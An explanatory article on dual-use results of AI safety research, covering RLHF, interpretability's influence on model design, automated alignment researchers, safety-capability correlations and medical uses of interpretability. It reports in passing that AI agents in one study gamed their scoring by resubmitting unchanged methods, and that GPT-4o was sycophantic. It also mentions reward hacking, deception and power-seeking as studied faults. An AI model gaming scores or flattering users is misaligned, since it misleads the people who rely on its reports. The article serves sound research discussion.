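# Sharing dual-use AI advances that come out of safety research: benefits, safeguards and who decides

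## What is a dual-use advance from safety research?

AI safety research is work whose stated aim is to make AI systems understandable, controllable or harder to misuse. It sometimes produces unexpected results. For example, a technique meant to make a chatbot follow human wishes may also make it easier to sell, or a safety test may bring out a model's skill at breaking into computers. Such a result is a dual-use advance if it could bring both real benefit and serious harm. The people who hold it must decide who else may have it and in what form.

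### The basic vocabulary

A present-day AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. A capability is something the model can do, measured by its success on tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence, specifies that a capability is what a system can do "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model may fail a task when a user types a plain question and pass it when somebody adds software tools or a little further training.

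Safety research is harder to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, says the technical work aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides the field into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. These areas cover work as varied as testing a model's hacking skill and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

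Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safetywashing* that the field of AI safety "remains poorly defined", and their measurements support this. They used dozens of open language models' results on standard tests to build a measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety tests tracked it. Around half of the safety tests correlated highly with general capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper. On those tests, a model that got better at everything would tend to look safer even if nobody had worked on its safety.

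One cannot reliably sort results into safety and capability by their content. Defining them by stated aim avoids this problem, but anyone can claim to be aiming at safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns of developers relabelling plain performance gains as safety progress, and a firm with a lucrative new technique has some reason to do so. With that caution, a by-product is a capability, method or scientific finding that safety research produced without aiming at it.

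Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. To measure it, researchers set two groups the same task, give one the model and the other, say, an ordinary internet connection, and compare the results. If 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure with web searches alone and 45 of 100 finish it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that safety testing should measure uplift on harmful tasks. Testing whether a model ever produces dangerous text doesn't show whether reading that text makes anyone more able to cause harm.

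Marginal risk is easy to confuse with uplift. It is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, including with other AI models. If an equally able model is already free to download, a new one could show the full 15 points of uplift over web search and still add next to no marginal risk.

How much control a developer keeps depends on where the model runs. Under hosted access, it runs on the developer's servers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can limit what it answers, watch for misuse and cut a user off. Vetted access is a variant in which people who pass a check get a stronger or less restricted model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can then run and alter the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models have "no undo button", meaning that the release can't be reversed.

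The ability to alter an open-weight model matters as much as the permanence of its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge such a model by the greatest capability a well-resourced outsider could bring out through fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). The model may look much less dangerous as released. On this view, an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted model does. Keeping a model hosted doesn't restrict access to similar capabilities for long, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

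### Two senses of dual-use

A dual-use technology is ordinarily one that people can apply directly to good or harmful ends. Nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs, is the standard example. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that identify flaws in software. The same list of flaws can help a program's owner repair it or an intruder break in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term in this sense when it notes that many dangerous capabilities are dual-use. It proposes distinguishing the two uses and blocking only the misuse, so that the benefits are kept.

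Safety methods can be directly dual-use even when they don't make any model more capable. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques for making a model refuse a request don't depend on what it refuses. The same training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing a massacre. They cite reporting that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann do not want the research to stop, but they complain that the field has worried about the harm its methods do by accident and hardly at all about how a government or a company might deliberately misuse them.

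"Dual-use" has another meaning among people who work on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a 2023 forum post, explains it with a toy game. Technologies form a tree, and players reach each one faster if they have already unlocked those it depends on. Several versions of superintelligent AI are at the far end of the tree. Some would turn out well and others badly, and as soon as anyone unlocks one, the hastiest researchers start to build it. Some players want knowledge or profit, and some rush for whichever superintelligence is nearest.

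In the post's terms, a technology is good if getting it without having to develop it would raise the chance that a good version comes first, given the state of the game and how the other players behave, and bad if it would lower that chance. Research is dual-use in what the post calls "the tech tree sense" if it is an important prerequisite to both good and bad later technologies.

The direct sense concerns only the technology, while the tech-tree sense also depends on what everyone else is doing. The same research could therefore be safe to publish one year and unsafe the next.

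A developer can reduce a direct danger by choosing whom to share with. For example, it can give the flaw-finding model to people who maintain important software and keep it from criminals. Choosing users does much less to reduce a tech-tree danger. Even if a cheaper way to train large models is shared only with researchers who mean no harm, it might still lead to a system that nobody knows how to control being built sooner.

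*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* also describes a looser usage, in which people call any technology dual-use if it advances both alignment and capabilities. They usually measure both on present-day systems, and a gain on either measure has no fixed connection to how superintelligence would eventually turn out. According to the post, any of these definitions is fine as long as people don't conflate them, which is easy to do because a single result can fit all of them.

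### Three kinds of by-product

Many safety results can be shared without much difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for the same customers, and says that AI rivals can share certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations with little downside. Dual-use by-products are harder to share because a competitor or an attacker would want them. The difficulty depends on whether the by-product is a method, a scientific finding or an ability of a particular model.

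Some dual-use advances are methods that make AI systems more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers worked on it for alignment before it proved commercially valuable. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes this kind of overlap as close to inevitable, since an AI that does not do what its user wants is useless, and alignment is in that respect a type of capability. The post offers some reassurance, arguing that a method that can make a bad system workable should also work for a good one. It raises more concern about partial results, such as techniques that help a model cope with unusual inputs, because other developers can use those and ignore the rest of the safety plan they belonged to.

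A method is the hardest of the by-products to share selectively, because it consists of ideas, and a paper clear enough for colleagues to check is usually clear enough for a rival to copy. The rival needs computers and skill, but nothing more from the inventor. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, another forum post, imagines this happening with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. A team publishes a result with implications for performance, and the rest of the field, which had thought of interpretability as an academic curiosity, rushes to work on it. The time to prevent this would be before publication. The scenario is conjecture, and the post guesses that most interpretability research is poorly suited to making small improvements to existing designs, though it is less sure about wholly new ones.

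Safety research can also lead indirectly to findings and tools for other sciences. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, applied them to a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire traced much of the model's performance to the lengths of DNA fragments, which then served as the basis for a simple classifier that runs without the model. The biomarker is an indirect by-product of safety research, because Goodfire was looking for scientific hypotheses and safety research contributed only the kind of tool it used.

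A finding like this is a claim about blood, and a laboratory can test or use it without the model. Sharing the finding doesn't share the model's other abilities, so a scientific finding is often harmless once separated from the model that produced it, and publishing it in full is usually the natural choice. But a finding about what makes a virus spread more easily would be dangerous even as a single sentence, with no model attached. The tool is different because, for purposes of sharing, it is a method, and people can use it on other kinds of models.

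Safety testing can also reveal dual-use abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that researchers often discover a system's unexpected capabilities only after it has been deployed. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered some before release. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, testing showed that this general-purpose model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, through Project Glasswing.

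Calling this ability a by-product of safety research is a loose use of the term, because general training produced it and testing showed that it existed and how far it went. Still, a developer that had not tested for it would have released the model like any other, with no special decision to make.

A model's ability is stored in its weights, so reading about the ability does not give it to the reader. To share it, the developer has to give access to the model by hosting it or publishing the weights. This gives the developer far more control than the inventor of a method has, but distillation and detailed test reports can weaken that control. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which can copy some of an ability from a hosted system. Test reports can also contain methods that others can copy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research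 Priorities* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to just measuring them, could be sensitive to share. Such methods therefore need to be handled differently from a report's findings about the model.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from other releases

Few people have written about by-products of safety research as a class, and most release programmes on record instead concern general-purpose models or models built for a science such as biology. A typical example is Anthropic's product release of September 2026, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

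Such programmes are still relevant, because how an ability arose does not affect what people can do with it. A model that finds security flaws is as dangerous when used by an intruder, and as useful to a hospital's security staff, whether its developers trained it for that skill or discovered it by chance in a test. Either way, the developer can choose from the same forms of access and has the same trouble telling good users from bad.

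The resemblance is close for abilities but much weaker for methods. The inventor of a training technique can't host it on a server or suspend a user's account, so evidence about how well hosted access works is little help in deciding whether to publish the technique. Commercial motives and resources also differ. A company that sells access to a model earns money from releasing it and has servers and staff to supervise its use, while a university group with an unexpected result may have only the paper.

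## How does safety work make AI systems more capable?

Safety research has made AI systems more capable mainly through training methods. It has also given model designers some ideas, but people disagree about how useful those ideas were.

### Learning from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text in a huge collection of documents. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no special tendency to answer questions. If asked for a cake recipe, it may reply with another request for a recipe, because some documents contain lists of requests.

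Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adds people's judgement. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because two people who would never agree whether an answer deserves a six or a seven can often agree which of two answers is better. The comparisons then train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

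1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Equal rewards mean even chances, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people actually made.

The reward model can then grade millions of answers without a person reading them. The language model writes the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a flaw in the reward model can give a useless answer a high score.

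*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT from GPT-3. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, a method from alignment research had made up for a hundredfold difference in size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022, and training on human preferences became a normal stage in building a chatbot.

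Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tests, though mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reduced the decline. Most of the knowledge behind the better answers was probably already in GPT-3, and RLHF made it available to someone who typed a plain request. That is still a gain in capability if capability means success at tasks under given conditions. Ren and colleagues include a harsher view among the arguments they collect: people prefer smarter assistants, so training on people's preferences is partly just training for smartness, and the preferences that developers gather mostly concern business tasks such as code completion and copy editing.

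### Feedback on each step of the reasoning

In RLHF, people normally rate a whole answer. For a long piece of mathematics, a single rating doesn't show which line went wrong, and a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Under process supervision, people mark every step as good or bad, and a reward model learns to predict the marks. Developers can use this model to pick the soundest of many attempted solutions or to provide the reward in further training. The safety motive is to reward reasoning that people can follow and endorse, instead of whatever produces a good-looking result.

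Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by training a reward model on about 800,000 human ratings of individual solution steps. When this model chose among many attempts at each problem, the system solved 78% of a sample of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 72% when the reward model had learned only from final answers.

Process supervision is a real but narrow capability gain from work with a safety motive. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both purposes, lists it alongside RLHF and notes that past work has mostly been on mathematics. Its role in later "reasoning" models is also easy to overstate. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described in 2025 how it trained its R1 model, it listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The training relied largely on rewards for final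 answers that a program could check.

This kind of work grew out of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge. Ren and colleagues doubt that the work still belongs under safety. They complain that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores, without a particular safety problem in mind.

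### From reading a model to designing one

Interpretability can contribute to capability differently, by showing designers what a successful model is doing so that they can build something that does the same with less compute. The standard example starts with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022.

Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If the name "Tamsin Okafor" appeared on the first page and the text reaches "Tamsin" again, the head finds the earlier "Tamsin" and raises the probability of "Okafor". This takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer tags each word with the word before it, and a head in a later layer searches for the tag that matches the current word.

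Attention compares every word in a text with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text, and their computation grows only a little faster than the length. In 2022 they were still worse at language than attention models. That December, the "Hungry Hungry Hippos" (H3) paper traced much of the gap to poor performance on small recall tasks. In one, associative recall, the model gets a list of pairs and must return the partner of a given item. The H3 team sketched how a two-layer attention model could solve this task, and credited the induction-heads paper for the construction. They then designed a state space layer that could store earlier words and compare them with later ones. A small hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same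 size.

So interpretability research identified an operation that attention performs and that any more efficient replacement would have to reproduce. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, notes that interpretability researchers were also thanked for inspiring Hyena, a later design built on H3. According to the post, neither design will speed up AI much or is likely to become the state of the art. The post still treats H3 as evidence that better understanding leads to capability as well as safety, and it leaves open whether publishing such research is worth the risk.

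This research went further than the post predicted. Gu and Dao based the basic block of Mamba (2023), a better-known state space design, partly on H3's, and Nvidia has since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say whether research on induction heads contributed to these later models.

### Automated safety researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that they had given part of the research to AI agents. They built "automated alignment researchers" from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them to repair ten known faults in small open-weight models. Four of the faults concern honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The other six are obeying jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's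 refusals), obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, social bias, leaking private information, and reward hacking (scoring well on a stand-in for the goal without doing what the user wanted).

Four agents begin a run by surveying the published literature. Five others then work in parallel on one fault. Each agent proposes a training method, writes it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and submits its code to a monitor, which rejects methods that copy a stronger model's answers or use test data. If the code passes, the agent trains the target model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scores the outcome, and the agents read one another's results on a shared leaderboard before trying again, for up to 48 hours in total.

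The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each fault has three to five tests, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the improvements on them. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method fails outright if it significantly lowers the model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

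For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear. On sycophancy, for example, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap, depending on the comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in technical safety research to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results. However, the humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct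 comparison, but as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

In a final experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Training Meta's older Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, though it covered far more than ten faults.

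Little in the system's design is specific to safety. Literature search, code, short training runs and a leaderboard would work just as well for raising a mathematics score, and the agents found ways to improve a model largely from its own outputs, with no stronger model to copy. Methods only had to keep capability above a minimum, so the study does not show how far the same agents could have raised it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain".

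That worry has some force because the agents depend on having a score to raise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident. Even where results were easy to measure, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. An automated researcher built for safety could therefore help more with capability, where reliable scores are common, than with the hardest safety problems. This is an inference from the design, though, and half-hour experiments on small models differ greatly from the expensive training runs that produce leading systems.

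### The dispute over interpretability

Nobody in this literature seriously doubts that RLHF mattered commercially. The debate is mostly about interpretability, including what the term covers.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argues that work on concrete networks has led to very few capability gains and that most advances came from high-level insight mixed with trial and error. In reply to the H3 case study, Chan wrote that other papers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew none of the resulting ideas had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Stephen Casper, whose opinion the post includes, said that techniques for making a model easier to interpret often make it perform worse.

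Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says one could make "a very long list" of improvements that came from interpretability research. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to find a state-of-the-art design. Research on induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3. The discovery of "register tokens" improved vision transformers, and studying how transformers represent the position of a word helped make it possible for today's models to handle long inputs. Potts welcomes these improvements and wants the field to produce more of them, partly so that sceptical colleagues will take it seriously.

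Potts's list is good evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but weaker evidence that safety research does. Potts counts free-form, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, while Hobbhahn and Chan mean the narrower project of working out the mechanisms inside particular networks. Chan also points out that many people study networks with no safety aim. Of the examples above, only the path from induction heads to H3 clearly starts with safety researchers, and an acknowledgement in a paper doesn't prove that the design wouldn't have appeared without them. Mamba's later success makes Chan's claim about state-of-the-art models harder to defend, but Mamba is connected to that safety research only through a long chain of other people's work.

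Interpretability may improve capabilities more in the future than it has so far. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that it helps capabilities in proportion to how much it helps alignment, so the lack of effect to date could simply mean that the tools are not yet good. A contributor who signs as Lucius thinks alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expects that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, since people found current designs mostly through guesswork.

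Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepts that successful interpretability work would help both safety and capabilities, but still thinks it far better on balance than most capability research. Another commenter doubts that even successful work would improve capabilities much, because getting better performance out of training is hard, many people are already trying, and researchers who aren't trying are unlikely to manage it by accident. RLHF is a counterexample, since it made models more useful while its inventors were aiming at something else. However, RLHF was meant to change how models behave, and a method that succeeds at that will show up in a product much sooner than a description of models' internals.

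### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues measured how closely results on safety tests track general capability. They combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen general tests into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the score varied as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. General tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low.

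| Safety test | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | better answers about long texts, a task used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | better recognition of moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | answers closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | more equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 |
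| Calibration error | confidence that better matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | more resistance to attack | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | less repeating of the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | less hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The high figure for MT-Bench supports the suspicion that aligning a model with people's preferences largely means making it better at tasks. The negative figures show that a more capable model can be worse on safety. More capable models in the sample contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and they tended to flatter users more.

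These correlations come from comparing finished models, so they can't show whether a given safety technique makes a model more capable. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two versions, roughly as Chen and colleagues did with their capability floor. The finding that around half of the tests correlate with capability also depends on what counts as a safety test. The sample includes QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, because oversight researchers experiment with it. The study also leaves out transparency research because that field lacks established tests, so it can't settle the dispute over interpretability.

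Later studies fit the general pattern that scores on tests of knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour often don't. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty (whether a model's statements match the beliefs it expresses elsewhere) separately from accuracy (whether those beliefs are true). Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

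*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust any single correlation. One of the tests it examined asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Scores on this test correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge when they counted correct verdicts on both safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 when they counted only how often a model passed harmless records. The second correlation had been 0.85 when nine models had been tested, and it fell when the sample reached twenty. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 is not much bigger.

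Advances in capability can also help safety research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* used a language model to rate 477 safety papers and posts. Only 2.7% needed a leading model for their main result, though stronger models materially helped another 32.9%. The shares were higher among the most cited work, at 7.3% and 47.9%. In interpretability, nearly nine in ten contributions needed only older or smaller models, or none. These are one model's ratings against a written scale, but they suggest that most safety research doesn't depend on the newest systems, even when those systems improve it.

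### The case for methods that improve both

One response to this much overlap between safety and capability is to use it to get safety methods adopted. Safety measures often reduce speed or performance or add expense, which people in the field call an alignment tax. A method with a negative tax makes the model both safer and better, so developers will adopt it out of self-interest. RLHF spread through the industry without any law requiring it. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* appeals to the same motive by telling capability researchers that alignment work can enable them to launch products. Some alignment researchers hope for a method so effective that even a developer who cares only about power would choose to build a system safely.

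The usual objection is that a method can improve both safety and capabilities without making safe AI any easier to build relative to unsafe AI. Other developers may adopt the performance gains without the safety gains, so that everyone reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. Ren and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, developers will deliver it anyway, so safety researchers would do better to work on faults that persist or get worse.

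The argument for methods that improve safety and performance together is therefore strongest when nobody can get the performance without the safety, and RLHF does not clearly meet that condition. It rewards models for responses people like, including agreement. Potts recalls the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, after companies had used preference training for years. OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of the model's training and its system prompt.

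## What has safety research given medicine, climate science and other fields?

So far, safety research has given other sciences useful tools but very few confirmed discoveries. Most of the tools come from interpretability. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) traces the field to work on the safety of large models and describes a small but growing body of research that applies interpretability methods to scientific models.

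### How to read a scientific model

A scientific model can learn from DNA sequences or weather records much as a language model learns from text, by predicting missing or upcoming parts of the data. It may predict very well using patterns that no scientist has described. It can't explain these patterns in words, so researchers look for them in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

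A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to estimate some known property from a model's activations. If a probe can estimate the length of a DNA fragment, the activations must contain information about length. But the model may not use that information, and a probe can find only properties that researchers thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder can find features without such a list of properties. A common version converts a list of activations, x, into a longer list of features, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds the activations from those. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt list. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) expanded 1,152 activations into 4,608 features and kept 32 at a time. Because so few features are kept for any one input, each tends to respond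 to a recognisable pattern. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common. They can then alter or remove the feature and see how the model's output changes.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

The best-known medical result from these tools is the Alzheimer's study that Goodfire published in January 2026 with Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA, including cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The training data also recorded methylation, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active.

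Prima Mente added a classifier to Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's and trained it on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The classifier combined information from many DNA fragments into a single prediction for each person. According to Goodfire, it worked about as well as leading protein-based markers, but nobody knew which signals it relied on. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that Prima Mente wanted to know partly because it had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time to test them.

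Goodfire's probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades contained accurate information about both methylation and fragment length. To find out which mattered, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

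The length of DNA fragments in the blood plausibly matters because it carries information about how the DNA was packed and how the cell died. DNA in a cell wraps around protein spools called nucleosomes, and one spool with its connecting stretch holds about 167 base pairs.

Goodfire next checked whether fragment length was useful without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. With so many candidates and only 81 people, some would separate patients from controls by luck. Goodfire therefore repeated its selection on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 candidates it picked at least 90 times. It combined these in a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each measurement a weight and turns the total into a probability.

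This simple classifier was tested on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA. Goodfire reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every patient is paired with every healthy person, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the patient the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

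| Signals in the simple classifier | AUROC in the independent cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Twenty-five people make at most 156 such pairs, so one or two unusual patients can change the result considerably. The interval for fragment length starts only slightly above chance and overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. The study is therefore a good reason to test fragment length in more people, but it doesn't establish that length is the better marker.

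Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and notes that the participants came from a limited population. It also points out that interpretability identifies what drives a model's predictions, but not whether those signals reflect the disease or how the data were collected. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients and controls, and Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier that failed to generalize to new data would also score near 0.5.

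Goodfire says it is validating the work in larger cohorts and will publish the results, but none appear to be public yet. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that a clinical study called SANDBOX is already using Pleiades itself at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. It also reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, or 97% in combination with leading protein markers. Those figures are for the full model, so they don't validate the simple classifier. Clinical success for Pleiades also wouldn't show that Goodfire had correctly identified why it works.

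Other blood tests for Alzheimer's are much closer to clinical use. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared C2N Diagnostics' PrecivityAD2 for people as young as 40 with signs of cognitive impairment, according to *FDA Clearance of C2N Diagnostics’ PrecivityAD2 Blood Test Advances Precision Medicine* (2026), published by ADDF, a foundation that helped fund the test. UNM Rainforest Innovations (2026) reports that another company, Circular Genomics, claims an AUROC of 0.945 for an RNA-based blood test, with validation across nearly 2,400 people. Fragment length would have to add something to tests like these to be useful in a clinic.

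Goodfire also sells this kind of analysis, and Prima Mente was a customer. Goodfire's page for potential clients, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, calls the Alzheimer's result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. It may well be the first of its kind, but whether it is major depends on results from the larger cohorts.

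### Explaining genetic variants

Goodfire's work on genetic variants is much larger and has already produced a public resource. A variant is a place where one person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Most variants are harmless and some cause disease, but the effects of many are unknown. ClinVar, a public database where doctors look up variants, contains about 4.2 million, and roughly 2 million of those are "of uncertain significance". A family can wait years for a diagnosis because a child's variant is in that category.

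Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how the company worked with the Mayo Clinic to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. They used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire ran the model on the normal and altered versions of a sequence, then trained a probe to make the prediction from the difference in activations. Scientists at the Arc Institute and Nvidia developed Evo 2 with several universities and Goodfire, according to the institute's *Evo 2*.

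Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants whose effects ClinVar already lists, though the abstract of its preprint, *EVEE*, gives the number of variants as 833,000. It reports 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which the probe had not seen in training. Goodfire claims that this beats all existing approaches. These are the company's own results, and the preprint was still in peer review when Goodfire announced them. The results also come from variants that experts had been able to classify. Variants in the uncertain category may well be harder to predict, and there are no known answers to check those predictions against.

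A doctor can't tell from a score alone what has gone wrong, so Goodfire trained further probes to recognise known biological features, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins its RNA. The changes in the probes' outputs form a profile of what the variant probably disrupts, which a language model then turns into a short explanation. On 154 well-studied variants, explanations that used these profiles scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations based only on basic information about the variant. However, another language model gave these ratings, so they are weak evidence of whether a geneticist would agree.

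Goodfire has put the predictions online for free. The full dataset, released in April 2026 as Pearce and colleagues' *EVEE* (2026), has one row for each of 4,252,870 variants, with around 4,900 probe outputs per row. Researchers can check the predictions against their own experiments without going through Goodfire. The company describes the predictions as hypotheses that need laboratory tests and expert review. It also says that its probes can find only known kinds of disruption, so they would miss a wholly new disease mechanism.

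In the Alzheimer's study, researchers used a sparse autoencoder and found a signal they had not expected. The variant work instead applies established biological categories to a vast number of cases, which could help more patients sooner but is less likely to reveal anything new about biology.

### When there is little in the model to find

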